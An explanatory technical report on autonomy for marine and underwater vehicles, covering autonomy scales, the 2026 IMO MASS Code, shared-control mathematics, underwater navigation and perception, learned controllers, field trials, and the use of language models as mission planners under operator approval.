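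J3016 also separates remote assistance from *remote driving*, in which a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. People often call both "teleoperation". The standard does not count remote driving as automation, so an empty car that someone drives by joystick can be at Level 0. How often a Level 4 car needs remote advice does not change its level. Two fleets could both be at Level 4 even if one needs help every 10 kilometres and the other every 10,000.

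Ships have a scale of a different sort. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, needed to know which of its treaties would cause trouble for ships without crews. For this review, called a scoping exercise, it defined four degrees of autonomy, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* gives in full:

- Degree One: seafarers on board operate the ship, with some automation and decision support.
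- Degree Two: people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers on board can take over.
- Degree Three: people elsewhere control the ship and no seafarers are on board.
- Degree Four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

Degrees Two and Three differ only in whether anyone is aboard. IMO (2018) accordingly described the degrees as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship could operate at more than one of them during a voyage. Supervisory control of an uncrewed ship fits neither Degree Three nor Degree Four very well.

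The Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships avoided the problem with a grid, which the National Academies reproduce. One axis shows the software's role, from decision support to full autonomy, and the other shows whether the crew is on the bridge, elsewhere on the ship, or ashore.

### Grading the turbine inspection

In an inspection like the one at Hollandse Kust Zuid, the crewless boat might hold its own position while the pilot in Aberdeen steers the ROV by joystick, with depth hold on, and a detector marks suspected cracks in the video.

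On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, steering around the foundation is at level 1. Depth hold is at level 7, because the software acts and the display then shows the pilot the result. The boat's position-keeping is also at level 7. The crack detector might be at level 3 or 4, but it fits the scale poorly because it recommends a label, not an action. The inspection as a whole has no level, and averaging the levels of its functions would not produce a meaningful one.

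The ROV would probably score low on ALFUS because its pilot interacts with it almost continuously, although its difficult surroundings would raise the score. An exact number would require NIST's detailed measurements. The boat is at Degree Three on the IMO's scale if its position-keeping is treated as an aid to remote control. The ROV has no degree because it is not a ship.

Small changes to the job show how little the scales have in common.

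| Change | Sheridan and Verplank | ALFUS | IMO degree of the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot turns depth hold off | Depth control falls from 7 to 1 | Falls a little, because the pilot does more | No change |
| A crew boards the boat and runs the same software from there | No change | No change | Moves from Three to One |
| Silt thickens, and the ROV does the same work with the same help | No change | Rises, because the surroundings are harder | No change |

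Silt raises the only grade it changes, even though it makes a collision more likely. This is reasonable if the grade measures what the vehicle can do, but it would mislead a buyer who took the grade as a measure of safety.

### The case against a single number

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Department of Defense stop using levels of autonomy to design its systems. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that levels focus designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The division of work also changes between phases of a mission, and a person can control one function while software controls another, but levels suggest that a vehicle works at one grade throughout. The board wanted designers to specify which functions people and software would each perform, and when.

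A single number for autonomy doesn't show which tasks are automated. Two ROVs could fairly be called half automated if software looks for cracks on the first while the pilot steers, and the roles are reversed on the second. A software error is more immediately dangerous on the second, where the software steers. The number also doesn't show who would notice the error. If the second ROV's pilot is studying the steel for cracks, perhaps no one is watching where the vehicle is going.

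Some scales come with a warning that one level may not describe a whole vessel. The British industry code for crewless vessels grades control from 0 to 5 and puts tethered underwater vehicles at level 1, where the operator makes all the decisions. As quoted by the National Academies, the code also says that the level may differ between functions on the same vessel. Users easily forget such a note because they want a single number from the scale.

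The argument for the scales is that buyers and regulators need a common shorthand before they can discuss details. A coast guard comparing twenty boats cannot begin with a list of every function on each. IMO's scoping exercise shows that even a coarse scale can be useful. IMO reviewed its treaties degree by degree and found that the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person" was especially unclear at Degrees Three and Four. How the software worked hardly mattered for this review, because many rules assume that someone is on board. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey and certify ships, found the same assumption in its own rules. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* reports that 191 of its resolutions required a human presence on the ship.

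A scale of autonomy can sort rules or products if the user knows what it measures, but it cannot specify a safe design. IMO ran into this limit when it moved from reviewing old rules to writing new ones. IACS's *Comments on documents MSC 102/5/1, MSC 102/5/7, MSC 102/5/27, MSC 102/5/32* (2022) recommended that IMO re-evaluate its degrees of autonomy and write requirements for each function that software or a remote operator takes over from someone on board. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, IMO also asked its drafting group to consider amending the degrees if time allowed. In June 2023, IMO's safety committee agreed on "modes of operation" as a working term.

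### Function by function in the 2026 ship code

In May 2026 the IMO adopted what it calls the first global code for autonomous ships (IMO, 2026). The code is voluntary for now and covers cargo ships. Two reports on the maritime news site gCaptain describe it using the old scale. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, writes that the framework "defines four levels of autonomy", and Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, writes that the code "covers four degrees of autonomy".

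IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* does not use the four degrees of autonomy in its definitions, its chapter on how a ship operates or its model certificates. It comes closest when it defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". The belief that the code uses the four degrees probably comes from IMO's website, which lists them on the same page as its plans for the code.

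The MASS Code can apply to ships of all four degrees of autonomy, but some Degree One ships fall outside it because, under its preamble, enhanced automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. The code deals with functions instead of placing the whole ship in a degree. Shipping Australia (2026) describes it this way, as does Kasimatis in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, published by the certification company DNV.

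In place of degrees, the code has *modes of operation*. Paragraph 4.22 defines these as the conditions under which a ship's functions are operated: autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. Under paragraph 8.6, the description of a mode has to identify

- which functions are autonomous or remotely operated;
- which people or software perform each of them;
- who or what supervises each one;
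- where all of these are, on board or elsewhere;
- which other systems and people take part.

The mode may change between phases of a voyage, and the ship's documents must give the criteria and procedure for each change. The code also uses the four stages of Parasuraman and his colleagues without naming them. It defines a "control action" as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action.

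Each ship's certificate has an attached record with a table of functions, to be completed for each phase of the voyage. The table below follows that form for an invented survey boat. The code would not normally apply in full to a boat this small, though IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

| Function, during the dive | Mode | Performed by | Supervised by |
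|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Remotely operated | Boat operator, ashore | Master, ashore |
| Keeping a lookout | Autonomous | Software, on board | Boat operator, ashore |
| Avoiding collisions | Autonomous | Software, on board | Boat operator, ashore |
| Holding position above the ROV | Autonomous | Software, on board | ROV pilot, ashore |

On the old scale, this boat would be at Degree Three, or possibly Four. The table shows that the ROV pilot, who is busy steering the ROV, also has to notice if the boat starts to drift, a weakness that neither degree could show. An inspector reading the table could ask for someone else to watch for drift.

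The code divides navigation into planning the voyage, awareness of the situation, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. If crew on board, a remote operator or software can perform each of these four tasks, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible arrangements, without counting who supervises. Many of them would be foolish, but four degrees of autonomy are too few to distinguish the sensible ones.

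A completed table does not ensure that a person can supervise every function. The code defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises a control action, so the last column may name a program as a function's supervisor. A separate paragraph, though, requires human oversight of the ship's operations. A person named in the table may also have too many functions to supervise, which a reader would notice only by counting how often the name appears.

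### Shared control

The table has another limit, since a single entry for who performs a function does not say how the operator's and the software's commands combine in shared control. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)u_operator + a·u_software

Here u is the command that reaches the thrusters, and a is the software's share of control, between 0 and 1. The operator has full control at a = 0, and the software does at a = 1. The share can differ between directions of motion. A pilot who uses depth hold and steers by hand has set a to 1 for vertical motion and 0 for the rest, so each direction has only one controller.

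Blending works well when the pilot's and the software's commands are nearly the same. If the pilot's hand trembles around a steady course and the software commands that course, the blended command is smoother than the pilot's input. Blending works less well for stopping the vehicle. Suppose the pilot drives towards the steel at 0.4 metres per second, the software commands a stop, and a is 0.25. The vehicle slows only to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 metres per second. To stop it completely, the software would have to command 1.2 metres per second in reverse, which the thrusters may not be able to deliver.

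The worst failure occurs when both controllers are right. An ROV is moving forward at 0.5 metres per second towards a post 3 metres ahead. The pilot decides to pass on the left and commands 0.4 metres per second to the left. The software finds the right-hand side equally clear and commands 0.4 metres per second to the right. Counting right as positive, with a = 0.5:

u = 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0

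The vehicle goes straight ahead and hits the post after 6 seconds. Either command alone would have moved it 2.4 metres sideways in that time.

Changing the share does not help much. If the vehicle has to move at least 1 metre sideways to clear the post, it needs a sideways speed of at least 1/6, or about 0.17, metres per second. With these two commands, u = 0.8a − 0.4, so the vehicle clears the post only if a is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71, and hits it for every share in between. This happens because the safe commands form two separate groups, one on each side of the post, and an average of one command from each group can fall in the gap between them. Engineers call such a set non-convex.

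A real pilot would see that the vehicle was not turning and push the joystick further. That might work, but the software may also push harder as the post gets closer, and on a delayed link the pilot would notice late. In a better design, the software estimates which side the pilot wants before choosing one. If it joins the pilot on the left, both command −0.4, and the average is also −0.4. In some designs, the joystick also pushes back against the pilot's hand, so the pilot can feel a disagreement before it affects the vehicle's path. Neither remedy is perfect, since the software can misjudge the pilot's intention.

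### Switched control and mode confusion

The alternative is *switched control*, in which either the operator or the software has full control of a function at any moment. In the equation, *a* is always either 0 or 1. The ROV would then pass the post on the left or right, depending on which of them had control.

The weak point is the switch from automatic to manual control. Suppose software has been holding an ROV still against a current of 0.2 metres per second, and the pilot takes over with the joystick centred. A centred joystick means no thrust, so the ROV could drift 0.8 metres in four seconds. Designers can prevent this by starting manual control from the software's last command and handing over gradually. The human side of a takeover, especially how long people need to understand the situation, is a separate problem.

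Even when the equipment works as designed, switching can also cause *mode confusion*, in which the operator believes that a system is in one mode when it is in another. A pilot who wrongly thinks that station-keeping is on may let go of the joystick to write a note, and the same current will then carry the ROV into steel 1.5 metres away in 7.5 seconds. A pilot who has forgotten that station-keeping is on may nudge the vehicle sideways, see it return to its old position and suspect a faulty thruster.

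In April 2006, a Predator B, a large drone operated by US Customs and Border Protection, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched consoles. The control station had two almost identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot's console locked up and he moved control of the aircraft to the other one. The lever that adjusted the camera's iris in camera mode controlled the engine in pilot mode, and it was in the position that cut off the fuel. The pilot had not followed the checklist, which required him to match the levers before switching. The engine stopped, and the crash destroyed the aircraft but injured no one.

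The investigators attributed the error to the pilot, but the design made it easy to make because one lever had two functions and its position didn't show which was active. Remote operation creates more opportunities for such mistakes. A remote operator can't feel an autopilot disengage, as an operator on board often can, and has to rely on an on-screen indicator. If the link has a long delay, the indicator shows the mode the vehicle was in seconds earlier, and a command to change the mode may not have reached the vehicle yet.

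Under the 2026 ship code, operators must be able to tell which systems they can control and where control is being exercised. Only one location may have control at a time, and both the ship and the remote centre must clearly show which one has it. These rules would help when two people each think the other is steering. They would have helped less at Nogales, where the pilot knew which console had control but not what its lever would do.

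## Machine perception, navigation and motion control

Before software can take over tasks such as keeping a lookout or holding position, it has to work out from sensor readings where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. Each calculation in this process relies on the one before, so an early error can send the wrong command to the thrusters even if every later step works correctly.

### From one frame to the thrusters

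If an ROV circles a monopile with no one at the joystick, its software processes one camera frame and one sonar frame in roughly six steps.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Image correction | Raw camera image | Image with less haze and truer colours |
| Detection or segmentation | Corrected image | Boxes around suspected defects, or a label for every pixel, with scores |
| Position estimate | Sonar echoes, camera images, speed, depth, turning rate | Position, heading and speed, with their uncertainty |
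| Map | Distances to surfaces, position estimate | Three-dimensional grid of occupied, free and unseen space |
| Path | Map and task | Series of waypoints |
| Thruster command | Next waypoint, position estimate | Thrust for each thruster |

Image correction relies on a model of what water does to a picture. In simplified form, the model is

I = J·e^(−βd) + B(1 − e^(−βd))

where I is the brightness the camera records, J the brightness the steel would have without the water, d the distance, β the rate at which the water removes light, and B the brightness of the haze. Light from the steel fades with distance while the haze builds up. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AQUAACT*, use a fuller version to add realistic water to simulated pictures. Correction software runs the model backwards to estimate J.

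Image enhancement cannot recover detail that never reached the camera. If the water's attenuation coefficient β is 1 per metre and a crack is 10 grey levels darker than the surrounding steel on a 256-level scale, the camera receives a difference of 3.7 levels from 1 metre away and 0.8 levels from 2.5 metres. The second difference is less than one step on the scale, so brightening the picture mostly brightens the noise. Glare from the ROV's lamps adds to the haze and makes the problem worse.

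Silt affects sonar much less, but a sonar image lacks a dimension. As Cafaro, Mariani and Galeazzi (2026), in *BRINA*, explain, a forward-looking sonar records how far away an echo came from and how far to the left or right, but not how high or low. If the sonar is at height h above the seabed and an echo comes from a stone at range r, the horizontal distance to the stone is

g = √(r² − h²)

At a height of 3 metres and a range of 5 metres, the stone is 4 metres ahead. Software that mistook the range for the horizontal distance would place it a metre too far away. Cafaro and colleagues calculate the height from the first seabed echo in each beam, which comes from the beam's lowest ray, at a known angle. The method assumes a flat seabed. In their simulation, on moderately rough seabeds sloping by 2 to 6 degrees, it overestimated the distance travelled by 3.9% on average when the seabed sloped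 down ahead and underestimated it by 2.6% when the seabed sloped up.

*Ariel Explores* (Singh, Dharmadhikari and Alexis, 2025) describes a robot that does its own mapping and planning. A neural network compares the pictures from two of the robot's cameras and calculates a distance for each pixel. A filter discards pixels where the two pictures match poorly, and the software adds the remaining points to the map. The planner then samples possible positions in free space near known surfaces and chooses the path that should reveal the most unseen space. It also rejects positions from which the cameras would see too little of the structure, because the robot needs visible surfaces to track its own position. Once the map is complete, the planner selects viewpoints that together cover every surface and looks for a short route through them.

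In the last step, the controller compares the next waypoint with the estimated position and divides the required force among the thrusters. If the position estimate is wrong by half a metre, even a perfect controller will hold the ROV half a metre from where it should be.

### Rare defects and false alarms

A detector gives each suspected defect a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that users can change. The threshold is hard to set when defects are rare, as they were at Hollandse Kust Zuid.

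A hypothetical crack detector examines 10,000 pictures of steel, 20 of which show a crack. The table gives assumed results for the detector at two thresholds, and for a system that never raises an alarm.

| Setting | Cracks found | Cracks missed | False alarms | Sound steel passed | Accuracy | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 18 | 2 | 200 | 9,780 | 97.98% | 8% |
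| High threshold | 12 | 8 | 20 | 9,960 | 99.72% | 38% |
| Never alarms | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9,980 | 99.80% | – |

At the low threshold, the detector classifies about 98% of the pictures correctly, yet 200 of its 218 alarms are false. Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but increases the number of missed cracks from 2 to 8. Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a detector here, since the one that finds nothing is the most accurate of the three.

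The cause is the small number of cracks. If p is the share of pictures with a crack, s the share of cracks the detector finds and f the share of sound pictures that trigger an alarm, then

share of alarms that are real = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With the low threshold, s is 0.9, f is about 0.02 and p is 0.002, which gives 8%. Developers often test detectors on image collections with far more defects than an ordinary inspection would produce. If half the images showed cracks, the same detector at the same threshold would score 98%. A buyer who saw only that figure would underestimate the proportion of false alarms at sea.

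The right threshold depends on what happens after each alarm. If a person ashore reviews the pictures and needs 10 seconds for each alarm, the low threshold requires 36 minutes of review, which is much better than missing six more cracks. But 200 false alarms could ruin the dive if each alarm makes the ROV stop and move closer to the steel.

Video gives the detector several chances to find the same crack, but its errors are not independent, because weed that hides a crack in one frame usually hides it in the next. If the errors were independent, a detector that missed 10% of cracks in each frame would leave only one in a thousand undetected after three frames.

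A high score does not mean that the detector is probably right. A network trained with only two classes, "crack" and "no crack", has to put a rope, a weld or a fish into one of them, and it may do so with a score of 0.99. Raising the threshold does not remove these errors. Recognising images unlike the training data is a separate task, which designers usually give to a run-time monitor.

### Position without satellites

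Satellite navigation signals do not reach a submerged vehicle, so it has to calculate its position from its own movement. A pressure sensor measures depth directly, so the main difficulty is finding its horizontal position.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and turning. Software adds up the acceleration to get speed and the speed to get distance, so a constant acceleration error b grows into a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

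A Doppler velocity log (DVL) considerably slows the growth of position error. It sends sound pulses to the seabed and calculates the vehicle's speed from the change in pitch of the echoes. Software adds up speed only once to get distance, so a constant error in speed produces a position error that grows in proportion to time.

An ROV that follows a cable at 0.5 metres per second for ten minutes covers 300 metres. If its Doppler velocity log (DVL) reads 0.5% too high and its compass is off by 2 degrees, its position estimate will be 1.5 metres too far along the cable and 300 × sin 2° = 10.5 metres to one side. After 20 minutes, the errors will be 3 and 21 metres. They grow because each new position is the previous one plus a measured movement. Any error in the previous position carries over, and measurements of movement can't be used to detect it.

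An ROV can correct its position estimate by sighting a landmark at a known position, such as a charted foundation, an acoustic beacon or a printed marker. The corrected position is only as accurate as the sighting. Unless the ROV also corrects its compass, the sideways error starts growing again at about a metre per minute.

Many vehicles combine their measurements in a Kalman filter, which predicts the position from the last estimate and then shifts it towards each new measurement. In one dimension, the size of the shift is a fraction K of the disagreement:

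K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

Here σ_p is the uncertainty of the prediction and σ_m is the uncertainty of the measurement. If the prediction is uncertain by 5 metres and a landmark sighting by 0.5 metres, K is 25/25.25, or 0.99, so the filter moves its estimate 99% of the way from the predicted position to the position calculated from the landmark.

This only works if the uncertainties are realistic. If an undetected compass fault has pushed the estimate 10 metres off while the calculated uncertainty is still 0.2 metres, K is 0.14 and a correct sighting removes only 1.4 metres of the error. If the software mistakes one foundation for another, the filter may jump to the wrong place and report a very small uncertainty. Engineers often set the filter to reject measurements that are implausibly far from the prediction. This excludes many false landmarks, but a filter whose calculated uncertainty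 is too small will also reject the true landmark that could have corrected it.

Cameras can also measure movement by following features from frame to frame. Light bends as it passes from the water into the camera housing, so software by Singh and colleagues estimates the refractive index during the dive to correct for this. When the images are unusable, a neural network predicts the robot's speed from its motor commands, inertial readings and battery voltage. The team trained it on four hours of piloted driving in a pool and about 20 minutes in the Trondheim Fjord. In earlier tests without usable images, the position estimate drifted by about 0.2 metres for every 10 metres travelled in the laboratory and twice as much in the fjord.

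### Recognising a place seen before

A vehicle without a chart of landmarks can use *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM), in which software builds a map from sonar or camera data while estimating the vehicle's position within it. If the software recognises a place the vehicle passed earlier, two points on the estimated path should coincide. The software uses this match, called a *loop closure*, to correct the estimated positions in between.

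In *InsSo3D*, Archieri, Cinar and colleagues (2026) tested this on a BlueROV2, a small commercial ROV, using a new kind of sonar that does measure elevation. In a flooded quarry, the vehicle covered 230 metres in 47 minutes. Its typical position error was 0.94 metres when it relied on the DVL, compass and other motion sensors, and 0.36 metres with SLAM. In a concrete test tank, the steel reinforcement disturbed the compass and the heading drifted by nearly 40 degrees. SLAM reduced the position error there from 1.78 to 0.09 metres.

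The abstract gives the error as below 21 centimetres, but the researchers calculated this after fitting the whole path to the reference path, which a vehicle cannot do during a dive. Although the paper's title refers to turbid water, the team ran the trials in clear water because it needed good camera pictures for comparison. Sonar should cope with silt better than a camera, but these trials did not test that.

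Archieri and colleagues also warn that their matching method is unreliable in surroundings that are symmetrical or have few distinct shapes. A bare monopile has both problems because a smooth steel tube produces much the same sonar image from every side. Anodes, cables and patches of growth would help the software distinguish the sides.

False loop closures can be worse than none, because they distort a roughly correct estimate of the vehicle's path. To guard against them, Cafaro and colleagues require the shape of the seabed to match when a vehicle crosses its old track after a long detour. Echo brightness alone is not enough, because it changes with the sonar's viewing angle. The software accepts a match only when a second match agrees with it.

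Even correct loop closures do not remove every error. If a sonar overestimates every distance by 4%, the path and the map are both 4% too large, and the path still closes perfectly. Heading is another weak point. *SOL-SLAM* (2026) reports sonar-only SLAM running eight times a second on a small onboard computer while a person steered the vehicle around a swimming pool. The system tracked straight-line movement well, but its heading estimate drifted.

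### Learned motion control

The last step usually uses a PID controller, the kind that holds depth. Its proportional, integral and derivative terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses equations for the vehicle's motion to predict the next few seconds and selects the commands with the best predicted result. Both methods need parameters set for the particular vehicle.

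Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error. A *policy*, usually a neural network, turns sensor readings into commands. A simulator calculates what the vehicle would do, and a formula called the reward scores the result. Training adjusts the policy to raise its score. *Fast Policy Learning for 6-DOF Position Control of Underwater Vehicles* (Tunçay, Andres and Carlucho, 2025) uses a reward that penalizes errors in position and angle, strong turning commands, fast rotation and sudden changes of command. The quickest of the paper's three learning methods produced a stable controller in under three minutes, with up to 4,096 simulated vehicles running at once on one graphics card.

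The team then put the policies on a BlueROV2 in an indoor tank without further training. On a spiral path, the best policy had a typical position error of 0.10 metres, compared with 0.32 metres for MPC. When the researchers pulled on the tether to disturb the vehicle, the errors were 0.08 and 0.23 metres. This is good evidence that training in simulation can transfer to a real vehicle, but weaker evidence that learned control is better than MPC, since Tunçay and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would improve their MPC. Cameras around the tank also gave every controller an accurate position, which an ROV at sea would not have.

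In their trials, the ROV also settled at a slightly wrong angle when they commanded a large pitch. They suspect that the simulator caused this error, because it assumed that the vehicle's weight and buoyancy act at the same point. On the real ROV, the two forces probably act at slightly different points, which creates a constant turning force. The integral term of a PID controller is designed to correct this kind of error by increasing the command until the error disappears. The policies received only the current errors and speeds, so they could not accumulate past error in the same way.

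Conventional controllers also do well where the task is simple to specify. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares ten controllers on a simulated pipeline-following task. In a turn, PID and MPC stayed within about one vehicle length of two leading learned policies. Two of the conventional methods, however, sent the vehicle into a constant small oscillation. An engineer who sees a fault in a PID controller can change one of three numbers and predict roughly what will happen, whereas correcting a learned policy usually means retraining it.

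Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded pilots, without a reward. Wu and colleagues recorded pilots' joystick commands together with the camera images for 2 hours at a freshwater spring in Florida and 17.9 hours in a simulator. They trained seven policies on the simulator recordings and ran each for 50 simulated episodes, in tasks such as following a diver and scanning a wreck.

The best policy completed 10 of its 50 episodes, and two others completed 9 each. Across all 350 episodes, 72% included a collision, and no policy completed more than 6 episodes without a collision. The main exception was following a diver, at which one policy succeeded in all five attempts. Models also trained on large collections of pictures, text and land-robot data did no better than the best small models.

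Most of the policies began a task correctly but failed to complete it. They touched the seabed in 139 episodes, drifted away from the target in 103 and spun in place in 58. One policy succeeded every time it scanned the wreck from right to left, but never from left to right. A likely reason for the gradual failures is distribution shift caused by the policy's own errors, in which a small steering error brings the vehicle to a view that the pilots' recordings do not contain and the next command is likely to be worse.

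Throughout these tests, a conventional flight controller held the ROV level and at depth, while the policy controlled only where it went. This division is sensible because holding the vehicle steady requires faster corrections than the policies made. The benchmark left out wind-turbine inspection, partly because less than 3% of the training pictures showed it.

Researchers try to narrow the gap between simulation and sea by varying the simulated conditions, so that the policy does not depend on one exact set. Wu and colleagues used three levels of drag and several kinds of water, and checked that the simulated ROV's steady speeds were within about 8% of the real one's for moderate joystick movements. After training on the simulated recordings, one model needed only 3.7 minutes of real driving to predict the pilot's sideways commands about as well as it did from 28 minutes without them. But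 predicting a pilot's commands is easier than driving, where errors build up, and the team has not yet let the policies steer the real ROV.

### Trials in real water

*Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), reports the most detailed recent field result, in which a 10-kg ROV docked itself at a depth of 90 metres. A Kalman filter combined a camera view of printed markers with DVL and inertial readings, and a PID controller steered the vehicle. The published control design used no learned policy.

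| Approach | Successful dockings with the first route | After the team moved the waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| From the front | 9 of 10 | Not changed |
| From the left | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| From the right | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The first route came from shallow-water tests, in which the ROV had docked from the front 13 times in a row. At 90 metres there was no daylight, and the ROV tended to lose sight of the markers as it turned the corners of the station. The team moved the waypoints further out, which kept more markers in view. The improvement therefore comes partly from adapting the route to this station. With only ten trials per side, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and nearly 100%.

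The remaining failure on the right happened because fish covered the markers at the start of the approach. Fish also briefly hid a marker during another docking, but the ROV recovered once the marker was visible again. The compass would normally have helped when markers were hidden, but it drifted, probably because of the metal structure nearby, and the team had removed it from the filter. Each fault alone might have been harmless, but losing the compass left the ROV more dependent on a clear view of the markers.

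The team also chose times when the current was suitable, so the results do not cover all conditions at the site. The ROV remained on a data cable through which people could intervene. The table shows how often it docked, but the paper does not report how often people had to intervene.

Docking is simpler than inspecting a foundation, because it ends at a fixed point. *AquaOrbit* (2026) points out that a vehicle circling a target has to keep correcting its position and find the target again each time it leaves the camera's view.

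Singh and colleagues ran a test closer to a real inspection in a submarine dry dock in Trondheim. They filled the dock with unfiltered fjord water, which limited visibility to about 2.5 metres, and placed a dummy subsea structure inside. A person steered the robot down to the floor. The robot then explored a volume of 20 by 20 by 3 metres for ten minutes, inspected the mapped surfaces from at most 1.5 metres away, and returned to its starting point. The paper mentions no intervention after the descent.

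This was a single demonstration, and the robot did not look for defects. Singh and colleagues judged its navigation mainly by comparing pictures from the start and end of the dive, which were nearly identical. The match shows that the robot returned to the right place, but it is weaker evidence of how accurate its position was along the way. Their planner came from work with aerial drones inside ships' ballast tanks and needed little change, which suggests that path planning transfers between vehicles more easily than perception does.

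Crewless boats can use satellite positioning in the open, but quay walls can block or reflect the signals. Cafaro and colleagues tried their sonar method at sea on crewless boats in ten missions at six sites, using two makes of sonar, in calm water and in waves. The missions tested position estimates and loop closures, but not autonomous steering. In the accompanying simulation, an underwater vehicle surveyed ten seabeds along the same 400-metre route, and its average position errors ranged from 1.3 to 7.5 metres. Errors of that size may be acceptable for a seabed map, but not for an ROV working 2 metres from a monopile.

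Companies have reported more ambitious work, but in less detail. According to Marine Technology News, FlatFish, an underwater vehicle made by the Italian contractor Saipem, completed several fully autonomous inspections of structures and pipelines in tests with the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. The article gives no figures for failed attempts or human interventions.

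## Language models as mission planners, assistants and pilots

A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Once trained, it can answer questions, summarise documents and write plans or commands. Some versions also accept images. Conventional planning software needs coordinates and a list of actions in a fixed format, but an LLM may let operators give software the kind of order a pilot would give a colleague, such as "check the north side first".

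The harm an LLM's mistake can do depends largely on how directly the model controls the vehicle. A model that explains a fault log cannot move the vehicle. When a model writes a mission plan, a person or a program usually has time to check it before the vehicle follows it. A *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motion commands, may leave less than a second for any check.

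### Diagnosing faults

Celi and colleagues at NATO's maritime research centre in La Spezia argue that the bottleneck in many sea trials is the time people need to work out what is wrong with a vehicle. They describe a dive on which a payload program restarts, the acoustic link gets worse and the DVL speed sensor occasionally loses track of the seabed. An operator could cope with any one of these faults, but together they cast doubt on the vehicle's position. To work out which fault came first, the operator has to compare logs that different devices recorded at different rates.

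In their proposal, an LLM would help in roughly this order:

1. Ordinary software passes the alarms, logs, vehicle state and mission plan to the LLM.
2. The LLM writes a short chronology and ranks the likely causes.
3. If the mission has to change, the LLM compares the few alternatives that the planning software considers feasible.
4. The operator decides, and any change goes through the usual planner and safety checks.

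Celi and colleagues would keep current LLMs out of stabilisation, position estimation and direct mission execution. An LLM could explain what an obstacle detector has found, but not replace the detector.

This position paper reports no trials, so it contains no evidence that an LLM speeds up diagnosis. An LLM could also slow it down. Suppose the restart caused the DVL to fail a second later, but the DVL's clock is two seconds behind. The log then shows the DVL failing first, and the LLM may write a convincing account with cause and effect reversed. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs are weak at reasoning about causes and time, and propose measuring time to diagnosis and the operator's workload.

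### From a sentence to a mission plan

*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several LLMs each have one narrow job. All of them draw on an *ontology*, a database of facts about vehicles, missions and equipment, with rules for deriving new facts. For example, one rule is that a vehicle can plan a path if it can locate itself and carries a path-planning program.

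One LLM matches the operator's request to mission types in the ontology. A second compares what those missions require with what the vehicle can do, and classifies the request as fully possible, partly possible or impossible. A planning LLM then puts the available actions in order, using the ontology's list of what must be true before each action and what will be true after it. The operator can ask for changes. During the dive, another LLM starts existing programs for mapping or path following, and the operator can approve or edit each call. The design also includes an LLM for diagnosing faults, which the team has not yet tested.

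To test the feasibility judgement, the team asked for a 3D map of a structure and for the vehicle to "identify anodes which can then be tested". Three open models each judged three vehicle configurations, five times with the ontology's list of mission requirements and five times without it.

| Vehicle | Llama 3, correct with / without the list | Qwen2.5, with / without | GPT-OSS, with / without |
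|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the whole job | 3 / 5 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| Has no arm for testing anodes | 4 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 2 |
| Can do neither part | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

Without the list, the models often classified the vehicle with no arm as fit for the whole job. The list corrected this for GPT-OSS, but it made Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less accurate in assessing the fully equipped vehicle. An LLM may also be the wrong tool for this step, because once the ontology holds both the required and the available capabilities, a line of ordinary code can subtract one from the other without error.

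Each model then wrote five plans for a simple mapping inspection and five for the job with anode testing. GPT-OSS and Llama 3 produced workable plans for the simple job every time, and Qwen2.5 did so four times. Only GPT-OSS produced workable plans for the anode job, and only twice. Four of its five anode plans contained no redundant or contradictory steps, so at least two of those four would still have failed.

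The team ran only a simple plan in its simulator, with four steps and no faults. GPT-OSS called the four right actions without correction. On average, Qwen2.5 made 7.4 calls, 2.4 of them wrong, and needed human help 3.4 times. Llama 3 often produced output the software could not interpret, so the team left out its results. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But even five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and the team did not use a real vehicle.

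*Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for inspecting ship hulls with two underwater vehicles, using a language model with a learned controller beneath it. The operator types an order such as "inspect the port side of the hull", and a version of Llama turns it into structured tasks. A behaviour tree, a branching set of rules that people can read and edit, is meant to decide which task runs when. The operator can steer the leading vehicle by joystick. The other follows using a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for holding formation and keeping the chosen part of the hull in view.

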